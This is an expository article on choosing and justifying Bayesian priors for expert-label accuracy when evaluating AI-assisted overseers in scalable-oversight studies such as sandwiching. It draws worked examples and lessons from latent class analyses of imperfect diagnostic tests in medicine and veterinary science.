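# Prior distributions for expert accuracy in evaluations of AI oversight

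## What a prior on expert accuracy does in an oversight evaluation

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisors cannot fully check by themselves. One common approach is to give the supervisor an AI tool that points out possible flaws in an answer or gathers evidence about it. To test whether such help works, researchers ask an AI-assisted overseer (a person who judges AI outputs with help from an AI system) to label each of a set of AI answers as flawed or sound. They then compare these judgments with domain experts' verdicts on the same answers. Each expert verdict is called an expert label, and together these labels form the reference standard, which researchers treat as the truth when they score another judge.

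Experts also make mistakes. When an overseer and an expert disagree, the expert may be wrong, and when they agree, both may be wrong. A raw score against expert labels therefore mixes two error rates, and the analyst needs to know how often the experts err to separate them. An evaluation with one or two expert labels per item cannot determine this from its own data, so the analyst has to supply a prior, which is a probability distribution representing what the analyst believes about the experts' error rate before using the study's data.

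### The sandwiching design

Sandwiching is a well-known design for this kind of evaluation. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues described it in detail in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) and credited the idea to a 2021 proposal by Cotra, which nobody had yet tried. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias* (2025), see an earlier form of it in 2019 work by Irving and Askell.

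The name comes from the AI model's ability on the task, which lies between that of two groups of people. The non-experts below it understand the task but lack some skill or knowledge needed to do it reliably. The experts above it can judge the model's work. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model and may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts come in only at the end, to check how well the non-experts did. In an example that Bowman and colleagues borrow from Cotra, people with no clinical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model.

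The design depends on the experts' final evaluation, which Bowman and colleagues treat as an upper bound on the quality of supervision. They also allow an existing test set with known answers to replace the experts, and their own experiment did this with 100 questions from each of two multiple-choice datasets. The evaluation then depends on the accuracy of whoever wrote those answers, who may have got some of them wrong.

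Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to non-experts who want a professional specification for a website. In this setup, the final check is reserved for an expert, but in the large-scale runs a language model checked each requirement instead, on 37 test cases with simulated users. The team validated that judge separately, but it still has an error rate, so the arithmetic for a fallible expert applies to it too.

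*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, comes closer to the simple case where a verdict is either flawed or sound. It used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. A rating counted as correct if it matched a "golden" label of accurate or inaccurate from high-quality human raters, so the study's accuracy figures are rates of agreement with those labels. An AI fact-checker alone reached 87.7%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people who could see the AI's evidence took over the sentences on which it had low confidence. Jain and colleagues expect golden labels to become harder to collect from experts as AI improves.

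An expert label can be wrong because the expert does not know the specific method being judged. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One rater marked three AI criticisms of the same paper as correct, commenting "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable". Those verdicts may well be right, but binary labels alone would not distinguish them from the verdicts of someone who knew the procedure well.

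### Three free numbers and five unknowns

Suppose an evaluation has 400 AI answers, each with one expert label and one verdict from an AI-assisted overseer, and the two judges agree on 312 of them, a rate of 0.78. The full results might look like this:

| | Overseer: flawed | Overseer: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: flawed | 81 | 49 | 130 |
| Expert: sound | 39 | 231 | 270 |
| Total | 120 | 280 | 400 |

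Given the total of 400, any three of the four inner counts determine the fourth. The data therefore hold three free numbers.

The analyst has five unknowns to estimate from three free numbers. Four of them are the sensitivity and specificity of each of the two judges. A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly flawed items that the judge flags, and a judge's specificity is the share of truly sound items that the judge accepts. The fifth unknown is the prevalence, the share of items in the evaluation that are truly flawed. A judge's overall accuracy is prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity. In *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995) made the same count for two imperfect tests for a parasite.

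The usual tool for such data is a latent class model, which treats the true state of each item as unobserved and estimates every judge's error rates together. In its simplest form it assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the truth about an item is fixed, knowing whether one judge erred doesn't help predict whether another did. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, call this assumption questionable in many practical situations. Two tests may both catch severe cases and miss mild ones, and two people looking for flaws would probably both catch glaring ones and miss subtle ones. A model that allows for this needs one extra term for flawed items and one for sound items, which raises the number of unknowns from five to seven.

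Adding a second expert label to every item gives three judges, whose verdicts can form eight patterns. The proportions of those patterns supply seven free numbers, and there are seven unknowns, namely the prevalence and two accuracy rates for each judge. According to Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, the data can determine every parameter in this design, provided the three judges err independently. Two experts with the same training may not err independently. Each term that allows for dependence adds an unknown, while the data still supply only seven free numbers. With three pairs of judges and two kinds of item, there can be six such terms.

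With a single expert label, the gap is clear even under conditional independence. Each row of the table below reproduces all four counts in the example (figures are rounded to two decimals).

| Prevalence | Expert sensitivity | Expert specificity | Expert accuracy | Overseer sensitivity | Overseer specificity | Overseer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
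| 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The 400 pairs of verdicts are equally consistent with a mediocre overseer scored by perfect experts and a perfect overseer marked down by mediocre experts.

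The overseer's sensitivity suffers most. If both judges have a sensitivity and specificity equal to their accuracy, 0.85 for the expert and 0.90 for the overseer, then 100 of the 400 answers are truly flawed and the expert flags 85 of those. The expert also flags 45 of the 300 sound ones by mistake. Over a third of the "flawed" pile is therefore sound, and an overseer who rightly accepts most of those 45 answers gets marked wrong for it. Measured against the expert, a true sensitivity of 0.90 comes out as 0.62. Subtil and colleagues give the general formula: under conditional independence the measured sensitivity falls short of the true one by

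(1 − prevalence) × (1 − reference specificity) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) ÷ (share of items the reference flags),

where the sensitivity and specificity in the third term are those of the judge under test. Here that is 0.75 × 0.15 × 0.80 ÷ 0.325, or about 0.28. When the two judges' errors are dependent, a further term enters, and the measured figure can then be too high or too low.

### Why a larger sample does not help

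Unlike most priors in statistical work, this one keeps its influence as data accumulate. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed verdicts under a given set of parameter values. Every row of the table above implies the same proportions in the four cells, so every row has the same likelihood, and the analysis leaves the relative weights of the rows unchanged.

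Let c stand for the cell proportions (three free numbers) and r for two further quantities that complete the set of five, such as the expert's sensitivity and specificity. Then

posterior(c, r) = posterior(c) × prior(r given c).

The verdicts appear only in the first factor. With unlimited items, the analyst would know c exactly but would still be left with the second factor, which comes entirely from the prior. Statisticians call such a model nonidentifiable, meaning that different parameter values fit the data equally well, so collecting more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

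In the running example, the agreement rate of 0.78 has a margin of error of about 0.04. With 40,000 items the margin would shrink to about 0.004, but the overseer's accuracy could still be anything from 0.78 to 1.00.

However, if the two judges are conditionally independent and both do better than chance, these counts rule out an accuracy below 0.78 for either of them. An analyst would notice that a prior with most of its weight on expert accuracies of 0.70 conflicts with the data, but would see no such conflict when choosing between 0.80 and 0.95.

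### From agreement to accuracy

For many purposes the analyst can skip the five parameters and work with overall accuracy alone. Three quantities are enough:

- A, the share of items on which overseer and expert agree
- e, the expert's accuracy
- p, the shared-error rate, here the share of the expert's errors on which the overseer is also wrong

The expert is wrong on a share 1 − e of the items. On a part p of these the overseer is wrong too, and because only two verdicts are possible, the two judges then agree. So they agree wrongly on (1 − e)p of all items, and they agree rightly on the rest of their agreements, A − (1 − e)p. The overseer is also right wherever the expert is wrong and the overseer is not, which adds (1 − e)(1 − p). The sum of the two is

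overseer accuracy = A + (1 − e)(1 − 2p).

This holds for any binary verdicts, with no assumption about independence. The data supply A. The analyst has to supply e and p.

Agreement with the expert overstates the overseer's accuracy when p, the share of the expert's errors that the overseer also makes, is above one half, and understates it when p is below one half. When p is exactly one half, agreement equals accuracy whatever the value of e. In the running example, with e at 0.85 and p at 0.7, the overseer's accuracy would be 0.72, below the raw agreement of 0.78.

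Conditional independence gives a convenient value for p. If the expert's mistakes tell us nothing about the overseer's, the overseer errs on those items as often as on any others, and p equals the overseer's overall error rate. Substituting this and solving gives

overseer accuracy = (A + e − 1) ÷ (2e − 1).

When the overseer and the expert agree on 78% of answers (A = 0.78), an assumed expert accuracy of 0.80 implies an overseer accuracy of 0.97, 0.85 implies 0.90, and 0.95 implies 0.81. If the expert's accuracy is 0.85, for example, the expert is wrong on 60 of the 400 answers. The overseer repeats 6 of those mistakes, so 306 of the 312 agreements are correct. The overseer is also right on the other 54 answers that the expert got wrong, which makes 360 correct verdicts out of 400.

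Conditional independence applies separately to flawed items and to sound ones, and p equals the overall error rate only if at least one of the judges errs equally often on both kinds. That condition fails in the last row of the earlier table, where both judges have perfect specificity and miss about a third of the flaws. All their errors therefore fall among the flawed items and overlap more than one would expect from the overall rates. The expert's accuracy is 0.84 and the overseer's is 0.82, but the short formula would give about 0.91 for the overseer. An analyst who suspects that both judges mostly err by missing flaws should use the full model or choose p directly.

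The lower the expert accuracy an analyst assumes, the higher the overseer's estimated accuracy. Under the short formula, the overseer in this example is more accurate than the expert only if the expert's accuracy is below about 0.874. The main long-run question for sandwiching studies is whether assisted non-experts can match or surpass experts, and the answer here depends on the expert's accuracy, which the study did not measure. Bowman and colleagues take the experts as an upper bound, which assumes the answer by restricting expert accuracy to between 0.874 and 1 and overseer accuracy to between 0.78 and 0.874.

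Comparisons between two methods of oversight are less sensitive to errors in the expert labels, but those errors can still distort them. If both methods are scored against the same labels, the true gap between them is the gap in agreement minus 2(1 − e) times the gap in p. Jain and colleagues found that the combination of people and AI led the AI alone by 3.6 points. If, for illustration, the golden labels were 95% accurate, the combination would have to share 36 percentage points more of the labels' errors than the AI does for that lead to vanish, which seems a lot. A version with unassisted people led by only 1.6 points, so a difference of 16 points in shared errors would be enough to erase its lead. People who check facts online may well repeat the mistakes of others who checked the same facts.

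AI assistance may itself change p. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data of Bowman's group and found that participants' gains on exam-style questions may have come partly from answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. An overseer who does this takes on the model's errors. p then depends on how often the model and the expert are wrong together, and a prior on that rate needs its own evidence.

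### Writing the belief down as a beta prior

An analyst is rarely sure that experts are right exactly 85% of the time. Analysts usually express a belief about a proportion as a beta prior, a distribution on the range from 0 to 1 whose density at x is proportional to x^(α−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1). Its mean is α ÷ (α + β). Joseph and colleagues describe a beta prior as holding as much information as an earlier sample of α + β cases, α of which were positive. The total, α + β, is the equivalent sample size.

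A beta prior with α = 34 and β = 6 has a mean of 0.85 and an equivalent sample size of 40, as if the experts had already judged 40 items and got 34 right. About 95% of its probability lies between 0.73 and 0.94. If the judges err independently, the data in the example exclude expert accuracies below 0.78. For the remaining range, 0.78 to 0.94, the short formula gives overseer accuracies from 1.00 down to 0.82. The prior's 40 imaginary items therefore affect the width of the result more than the 400 real items do, and this would still be true with 4 million real items.

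An evaluation can't really avoid having a prior on expert accuracy. Joseph and colleagues point out that fixing a parameter at a known value is the same as giving it a prior with all its weight on that value. Scoring overseers directly against expert labels therefore puts all the prior's weight on perfect expert accuracy (e = 1), usually implicitly.

### What makes a prior defensible

A prior on expert accuracy has to be justified independently of the data, because the data can do little to correct it. Lewis and Torgerson insist that a prior built on outside evidence needs a robust justification and must not be an arbitrary guess, since it may strongly influence the results.

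A prior on expert accuracy should at least have a named source, so that readers can find out if it is wrong. They could check a statement that specialists got 92 of 100 items right in a particular test, or that a particular panel gave a range of 0.80 to 0.95 in answer to a particular question, but "experts are usually right about 90% of the time" gives them nothing to check.

The source also has to match the items in the evaluation. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a diagnostic test's accuracy depends on the population under study and is not a fixed property of the test. The accuracy of expert judges surely varies at least as much. It will depend on the difficulty of the items, the time allowed, and how far the items are from the expert's own specialty, as with the scientist who passed criticisms of an unfamiliar procedure. The mix of flawed and sound items should match too, because a judge's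 overall accuracy changes with the mix if their sensitivity and specificity differ.

The prior should also account for bias that the analyst already knows about. For example, when accuracy is inferred from agreement between experts, a mistake they both make counts as a success, so an estimate that assumes they err independently tends to be too high. If the direction of a bias is clear, the analyst should move the centre of the prior and say by how much, rather than widen the prior around a centre known to be wrong.

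The width of the prior should reflect doubt about whether the source's accuracy figure applies to the evaluation, as well as the size of the source. For example, the specialists answered 92 of 100 test items correctly. Taken at face value, this gives a beta prior with α = 92 and β = 8, which puts 95% of its weight between about 0.86 and 0.96. The short formula then gives an overseer accuracy between 0.80 and 0.89. An analyst who thinks the test only loosely resembles the evaluation might count each item as a quarter of an item, which gives α = 23 and β = 2. The mean is the same, but the range for expert accuracy widens to 0.79 to 0.99, and the range for overseer accuracy to 0.79 to 0.98. The choice of a quarter is a judgement that people will differ over, but making it openly is better than counting all 100 items in full by default.

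Finally, the analyst should report how the results change with the prior. Joseph and colleagues recommend giving results for a range of priors where there is considerable controversy, especially if the priors are narrow. The most useful form is often a threshold. If the evaluation in the running example is meant to show that the overseer reaches an accuracy of 0.85, then under independence the claim holds for every expert accuracy from 0.78 to 0.90 and fails above that. A reader who believes the experts were right 95% of the time can then see that the claim fails.

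## Priors from published studies and specialist opinion in diagnostic testing

Medical and veterinary researchers face the same problem with diagnostic tests. Many infections have no test that is always right, so researchers have to judge a new test's accuracy by comparing it with another test that also makes mistakes. Since the 1990s, many have handled this by putting priors on the accuracy of each test, usually based on published studies, specialist opinion, or both.

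Joseph and colleagues reason that experience with a test is evidence about its accuracy, and that leaving it out is worse than stating it explicitly. The older methods also relied on assumptions. To get an answer from two imperfect tests, analysts treated some of the error rates as exactly known, and often chose which ones arbitrarily. The final result then didn't reflect any doubt about those values. A prior that covers a range of values is more realistic. Flat priors on everything have the opposite fault, because they discard what specialists know and can make intervals much wider than necessary.

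The approach has become common. *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard*, a systematic review of 64 studies, found that use of latent class models had grown sharply over a decade, notably for infectious diseases.

### The Strongyloides survey

*Strongyloides* is a parasitic roundworm that lives in the human intestine. Joseph and colleagues had data on all 162 Cambodian refugees who reached Montreal between July 1982 and February 1983. Each had a stool examination, in which someone looks for the parasite under a microscope, and a serology test, which detects antibodies in the blood. The stool examination was positive for 24.7% of them and serology for 77.2%. Both tests were positive for 38 people and negative for 35. Serology alone was positive for 87, and the stool examination alone for 2.

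The gap arose because stool examinations miss many infections, while serology can react to other parasites or to a cured infection. The sizes of these errors were uncertain, so the team consulted a panel of experts from the McGill Centre for Tropical Diseases. They used the literature and clinical opinion to set a 95% range for the sensitivity and specificity of each test, then turned each range into a beta prior. They knew very little about the prevalence of infection among the refugees, so they gave it a uniform prior from 0 to 1.

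| | Panel's 95% range | Beta prior (α, β) | Equivalent sample size | Estimate from both tests (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stool sensitivity | 5–45% | 4.44, 13.31 | 18 | 0.31 (0.22–0.44) |
| Stool specificity | 90–100% | 71.25, 3.75 | 75 | 0.96 (0.91–0.99) |
| Serology sensitivity | 65–95% | 21.96, 5.49 | 27 | 0.89 (0.80–0.95) |
| Serology specificity | 35–100% | 4.1, 1.76 | 6 | 0.67 (0.36–0.95) |

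The estimated prevalence was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.91. Either test alone gave a wider interval, from 0.41 to 0.98 for stool examinations and from 0.23 to 0.99 for serology.

The panel's confidence in the specificity of stool examination helped to estimate the sensitivity of serology. A stool examination is positive only if someone sees the parasite, so false positives are rare, and some people thought even the panel's lower limit of 90% for specificity was too cautious. Nearly all of the 40 refugees with a positive stool examination must therefore have been infected. Serology was positive for 38 of those 40, which is good evidence that its sensitivity is high.

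The data were much less informative about serology's specificity. Measuring it requires people known to be free of the infection, and a negative stool examination is weak evidence of that because the examination misses about two thirds of infections. The estimate of serology's specificity therefore hardly differs from the panel's opinion.

That opinion also accounts for most of the uncertainty about prevalence. The share of people who test positive on serology is prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity), which rearranges to

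prevalence = (share positive + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the share testing positive on serology is 0.772 and the test's sensitivity is 0.89, prevalence is 0.53 at a specificity of 0.36 and 0.86 at a specificity of 0.95. That range covers most of the reported interval.

### Converting a range to a beta prior

Joseph and colleagues used a simple rule that many later analysts have borrowed. The mean of the beta distribution is set equal to the centre of the range, and its standard deviation to a quarter of the range's width, because 95% of a roughly bell-shaped distribution lies within about two standard deviations on either side of the mean. For a range from L to U:

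m = (L + U) ÷ 2 and s = (U − L) ÷ 4

α + β = m(1 − m) ÷ s² − 1

α = m(α + β) and β = (1 − m)(α + β)

For stool sensitivity, the range of 0.05 to 0.45 gives m = 0.25 and s = 0.10. Then α + β = 0.1875 ÷ 0.01 − 1 = 17.75, so α = 4.44 and β = 13.31.

Suppose a specialist tells an AI evaluator that domain experts catch between 70% and 95% of the flaws in a certain kind of answer. Then m is 0.825 and s is 0.0625, so α + β is 0.1444 ÷ 0.0039 − 1, or about 36. The prior for expert sensitivity is roughly Beta(29.7, 6.3), which carries as much weight as data on about 36 flawed items.

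The rule doesn't reproduce the stated range exactly. The central 95% of this prior runs from about 0.69 to 0.93, because a beta distribution with a high mean has a longer tail on the low side. Another method is to find the beta distribution whose 95% interval matches the ends of the range. Joseph and colleagues found that the two methods usually give very similar priors.

A more serious difficulty is that the equivalent sample size rises steeply as the range narrows. If the specialist had said "80 to 90%" instead, the prior would be equivalent to 203 items. People may well give a range like that in conversation without meaning to claim so much experience, so an evaluator should convert the range to a sample size immediately and ask whether the specialist's knowledge is as good as a test on 203 known flaws.

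Printing both the range and the beta coefficients also helps readers catch mistakes, which are easy to make. In the 1995 paper, the coefficients for serology's specificity don't quite follow from the rule. A range of 35 to 100% should give about 4.93 and 2.38. The printed values of 4.1 and 1.76 correspond to a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.175, as if the range had run from 35 to 105%. The difference matters little because both priors are very vague.

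There is a larger mismatch in *Transrenal DNA-based diagnosis of Strongyloides stercoralis (Grassi, 1879) infection*, by Krolewiecki, Koukounari and colleagues (2018). They tested 359 people in Argentina and cited the 1995 method. They assumed a sensitivity of 81 to 88% for their serology test, but the beta prior they printed (α = 45.7, β = 15.1) has a mean of 75%. Their final estimate was 76.7%, which is below the stated range and close to the mean of the printed prior. This suggests that they used the printed prior in the analysis, not the one they had described.

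### Why serology's specificity did not move

Joseph and colleagues calculated their results with a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm that alternates between two steps. It first draws at random how many people in each group are truly infected, using the current values of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. It then treats those numbers as if they had been observed and draws new values for the parameters. Here the prior works exactly like extra patients. For serology's specificity, for example, the sampler adds the prior's α to the number of uninfected people with a negative result and its β to the number with a positive one. The team ran 20,500 cycles and discarded the first 500.

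With a prevalence of 0.76, about 39 of the 162 refugees were uninfected. Joseph and colleagues say this small number is part of why the specificity estimates stayed near the prior. However, the prior on serology's specificity carried only as much information as 6 patients, so 39 real patients should have easily outweighed it. A bigger problem was that nobody knew which refugees were uninfected. The algorithm classified them using the current value of the specificity, so the classifications could do little to correct that value.

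For the same reason, the prior equivalent to 40 items in the earlier oversight example could affect the width of the resulting interval more than the 400 real items did. The equivalent sample size is a good measure of how much experience a prior represents, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the data will outweigh the prior.

### What wider and narrower ranges changed

Joseph and colleagues repeated the analysis with every range wider by 0.10, and the interval for prevalence changed from 0.52–0.91 to 0.41–0.91. With every range narrower by 0.10, it became 0.58–0.94. They also analyzed serology alone, fixing its sensitivity at 0.80 and its specificity at 0.70 as if they were known, and the interval for prevalence was 0.78–0.99. With the panel's ranges for the same test, it was 0.23–0.99, almost four times as wide.

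The wider ranges lowered the bottom of the interval and left the top where it was. This is partly because specificity can't exceed 100%, so a range that already reaches 100% can only be widened downwards, which also lowers its centre. A lower specificity means more false positives and so fewer true infections.

Evaluators of AI oversight should expect the same effect. Someone who starts with a range of 90 to 100% for expert accuracy might widen it to 80 to 100% as a precaution, which moves the centre from 95% to 90%. In the earlier example, where the overseer agrees with the expert on 78% of answers, this change raises the overseer's estimated accuracy at the centre of the range from 81% to 85%, if the overseer and the expert err independently. An analyst who only wants to express more doubt should check whether widening the range has moved its centre.

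### Published figures that rest on an imperfect reference

Published accuracy figures often come from studies that had no perfect reference either. Page, Alberti and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of a Rapid Test for the Diagnosis of Cholera*, took this into account when they studied a dipstick test during an epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Earlier studies had put the dipstick's sensitivity at 92 to 100% and its specificity at 67 to 100%. Most of them used stool culture as the reference, which misses some cases. When the dipstick detects one of those cases, it is counted as a false positive, so the dipstick's true specificity was probably higher than the published figures.

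Page and colleagues therefore used wide uniform priors, from 0.8 to 1 for the dipstick's sensitivity and from 0.5 to 1 for its specificity. The specificity prior is a little odd because they suspected that the published specificities were too low, yet they centred the prior at 0.75, below the published range's centre of about 0.84. The published range already reached 100%, so they could only widen it downwards. A prior from 0.7 to 1 would have fitted their reasoning better.

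Page and colleagues also needed a prior for culture. They assumed that it never gives a false positive. For its sensitivity, they found only one relevant publication, in which culture detected 86 (66%) of 131 cases that at least one of four methods had found. They chose a uniform prior from 0.6 to 0.9.

This last choice clearly affected the result. The dipstick, used by a trained technician, had a specificity of 70.6% when scored directly against culture. The latent class model raised this to 85.3%. A prior of 0.6 to 0.8 for culture's sensitivity gave 91.5% instead, and a prior of 0.6 to 1 gave 81.8%. A standard measure of fit was almost the same for all three priors, so the data gave no reason to prefer one. Separate evidence supports the higher figures. When the team added a DNA test to culture and counted a patient as infected if either was positive, the dipstick's specificity was 88.6%.

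If a study scored experts against an answer key that contained mistakes, and the experts did not share those mistakes, their true accuracy was higher than the published figure. A prior based on that study should therefore be centred above the published figure.

### Combining reports with expert opinion

In *Latent class evaluation of three serological tests*, Rahman, Saegerman and Berkvens (2016) tested 335 livestock farmers and 300 patients with prolonged fever in Bangladesh for brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people catch from animals. They took the priors for prevalence and for the accuracy of one test, an ELISA, from published reports. For three further probabilities, which describe how the other two tests behave given the earlier results, they relied on experts from one author's department at the University of Liège in Belgium.

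The priors were very strong relative to the data. The estimated prevalence was 1.1% among the farmers and 1.7% among the patients, or about nine infected people in total. The prior on the ELISA's sensitivity carried as much information as data from 47 infected people, and 95% of it lay between about 0.55 and 0.81. The study's estimate of sensitivity for the farmers was 0.68, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.81, so it was almost the same as the published figure. One of the priors from the Belgian experts carried as much information as data from about 1,006 people, more than the 635 who took part.

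Rahman and colleagues tried other priors and concluded that these had no relevant influence. They reported that some sensitivities changed and their intervals widened, but they discounted this because the intervals overlapped. Overlap is weak reassurance, since very wide intervals will overlap even when the estimates differ a lot.

An oversight evaluation would have the same problem if flaws were rare. If only nine of several hundred AI answers were flawed, almost any prior on expert sensitivity would affect the sensitivity estimate more than those nine answers would, even if the evaluator knew which nine they were.

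### Fixing a specificity at 100%

Many analysts still treat one error rate as known. Page and colleagues did so for culture. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* (Otero-Abad, Armua-Fernandez and colleagues, 2017) did the same for a method of finding tapeworms in dead foxes by opening the intestine and identifying the worms by sight. The paper set the method's specificity to 100%, although the reported value was about 99%.

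Assuming perfect specificity can't have mattered much in their data, because they estimated that about 60% of the 300 foxes were infected, and a specificity of 99% would have meant about one false positive. The assumption is riskier when the condition is rare. Suppose 8 of 400 AI answers are flawed and experts catch 85% of the flawed ones. With a specificity of 99%, they would flag about 7 flawed answers and 4 sound ones. Over a third of the flags would be wrong, and an analyst who assumed perfect specificity would count all of them as real flaws.

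The assumption that specificity is close to 100% also depends on what a positive result consists of. A person who finds a tapeworm can show it to others. The assumption may be similarly reasonable for an expert who flags a computer program and supplies an input that makes it fail, whereas an expert who only ticks "flawed" provides no such proof.

### Which quantities get an informative prior

Analysts commonly use informative priors for established tests and flat priors for everything else. *Gauging the skin resident Leishmania parasites through a loop mediated isothermal amplification*, for example, took priors for two older tests from the literature and used noninformative priors for the new test and for prevalence. When evidence is limited, an analyst can choose a prior between these two extremes. *Evaluation of the Performance of the IDvet IFN-Gamma Test*, a study of cattle in Spain,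 gave a new test kit priors with larger standard deviations because there was little earlier information about it. In a doctoral thesis, Keddie (2024) went further with established tests by pooling estimates of their accuracy in meta-analyses and using the results as priors.

This pattern suits an oversight evaluation, where the expert is the established test and the overseer is the new one. The evaluation is meant to measure the overseer's accuracy, so a strong prior on that accuracy would partly assume the answer. Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph (2010), in *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies*, note that with two tests at least two parameters need substantive priors. The expert's sensitivity and specificity are the natural choice.

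Their calculations also indicate how good those priors have to be. They considered a study comparing a new test with an older one, with nothing known about the new test or the prevalence, and asked how many people it would need to estimate the new test's sensitivity with a 95% interval that was 0.1 wide on average. If the older test's sensitivity and specificity both lay between 0.85 and 0.95, the study would need 31,002 people, assuming the tests erred independently. If both lay between 0.6 and 0.8, no sample was large enough. An evaluation with one expert label per item has the same structure, so even a fairly confident prior on expert accuracy won't produce a precise estimate of overseer sensitivity from a few hundred items.

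Knowing the prevalence can greatly reduce the sample size a study needs. In one scenario where no sample had been large enough, Dendukuri and colleagues replaced the flat prior on prevalence with one centred on 70% and as informative as data on 100 people, and the required sample fell to 440. Medical researchers can rarely choose how many of their patients are ill, but an evaluator who plants flaws in AI answers can partly control the prevalence.

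### How often researchers justify their priors

*Accuracy of Tests for Diagnosis of Animal Tuberculosis* (Gomez-Buendia, Pozo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that used Bayesian latent class models. Thirteen based their priors on the literature, seven combined the literature with expert opinion, and five used only weakly informative priors. All 25 named some kind of source, but seven never tested how much the priors affected their results, and only three explained their sample size.

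Gomez-Buendia and colleagues also criticized the five studies that had avoided informative priors, because four of them had evaluated well-established tests, for which published figures or expert opinion were probably available. They considered flat priors reasonable for newly developed tests. In this field, then, analysts are expected to justify ignoring existing knowledge. Kostoulas, Nielsen and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies that use Bayesian latent class models*, ask authors to justify whatever priors they use, especially when the model is nonidentifiable.

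The review also compared the prior and final distributions in studies with informative priors. For sensitivity, the typical 95% interval narrowed from 0.37 to 0.24, and the two distributions overlapped by 61%. For specificity, the interval narrowed from 0.15 to 0.04, and the overlap was 30%. The data clearly added some information to the priors, but two thirds of the analyses involved more than two tests, which provided more information than an evaluator gets from a single expert label.

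For sensitivity, the width of the final interval was more closely related to the width of the prior (correlation 0.53) than to the sample size (−0.27). For specificity, the correlation with sample size was stronger (−0.64, against 0.41 for the width of the prior). This is probably because most of the animals were healthy, and only infected animals provide information about sensitivity. These are simple correlations between studies that differed in many other ways, so they are only suggestive. They are consistent with the brucellosis study, where the sensitivity estimates were based on very few infected people.

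Meat inspection resembles expert labelling more than the other methods in the review do, because a person examines a carcass and decides whether it shows signs of tuberculosis. The average estimate of its sensitivity was 54%, and studies of other kinds have put it below 40%. Gomez-Buendia and colleagues suggest that the differences come from the number and training of the inspectors and the time they spend on each animal, and describe the procedure as particularly hard to standardise. An evaluator who takes a prior from published work on human judges should expect a similar spread.

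### When an old result becomes a new prior

Bayesian analysts often use the result of one study as the prior for the next. This is sound in principle, since the result combines the earlier prior with the earlier data. When Dendukuri and colleagues planned a new *Strongyloides* survey, they used the 1995 estimates as priors and calculated how many refugees they would need to narrow the interval for prevalence from a width of about 0.4 to 0.1. No number was enough with the same two tests, but about 5,700 would be enough if they added a third, independent test of moderate accuracy. A standard calculation that ignores test errors would have given a sample size of 384 at most.

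The specificity of serology was still the weak point. The 2010 paper gives it as 0.67, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.95, and describes the figures as information from an earlier study. The prior in the 1995 paper already had a median of 0.72 and an interval from 0.31 to 0.96, so most of what looks like a finding is the panel's original opinion. The equivalent sample size for stool sensitivity rose from 18 in the 1995 prior to 68 in the 2010 one, so the refugees had added a lot of information. For serology's specificity it rose only from 5.9 to 7.4, which means the 162 refugees had added about as much information as one or two patients of known status.

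Dendukuri and colleagues kept the interval wide, so the reuse did little harm. The risk is greater when the original range is narrow. Suppose a panel says that experts catch 80 to 90% of flaws, and an oversight evaluation with one expert label per item uses that range as its prior. The evaluation may well report an expert sensitivity of about 0.85 with a similar range. A second team could then cite this as a measured value, and a third could cite both as if two studies had confirmed it, although all three figures come from the same panel discussion.

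Reuse can also lose information. In the 1995 results, a high specificity for serology implied a high prevalence. Dendukuri and colleagues lost this relationship by giving each parameter an independent prior, as most analysts do for convenience. A specificity of 0.90 and a prevalence of 0.60 both lie well within the reused intervals, but together they imply that about 57% of the refugees should have tested positive on serology, when 77% did.

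An evaluator can avoid both problems if the earlier team published its original prior and its table of expert and overseer verdicts. The evaluator can then start from that prior and analyse the earlier verdicts together with the new ones. This counts the panel's opinion only once and preserves the dependence between the parameters. If only the final estimates are available, the evaluator should at least compare them with the earlier prior and treat any estimate that barely changed as the panel's original opinion.

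## Priors from structured questioning of specialists

The range a panel of experts gives can decide the result of an evaluation, so it matters how the analyst obtained it. Gonçalves, Subtil and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis*, say that eliciting an informative prior (expressing what experts believe as a distribution) is hard and subjective, and needs careful dialogue between statisticians and experts. Some researchers go further and argue that analysts should use expert opinion only if they gather it by a fixed procedure and test the experts. Roger Cooke, who developed the best-known method of testing experts, is a leading advocate of this view.

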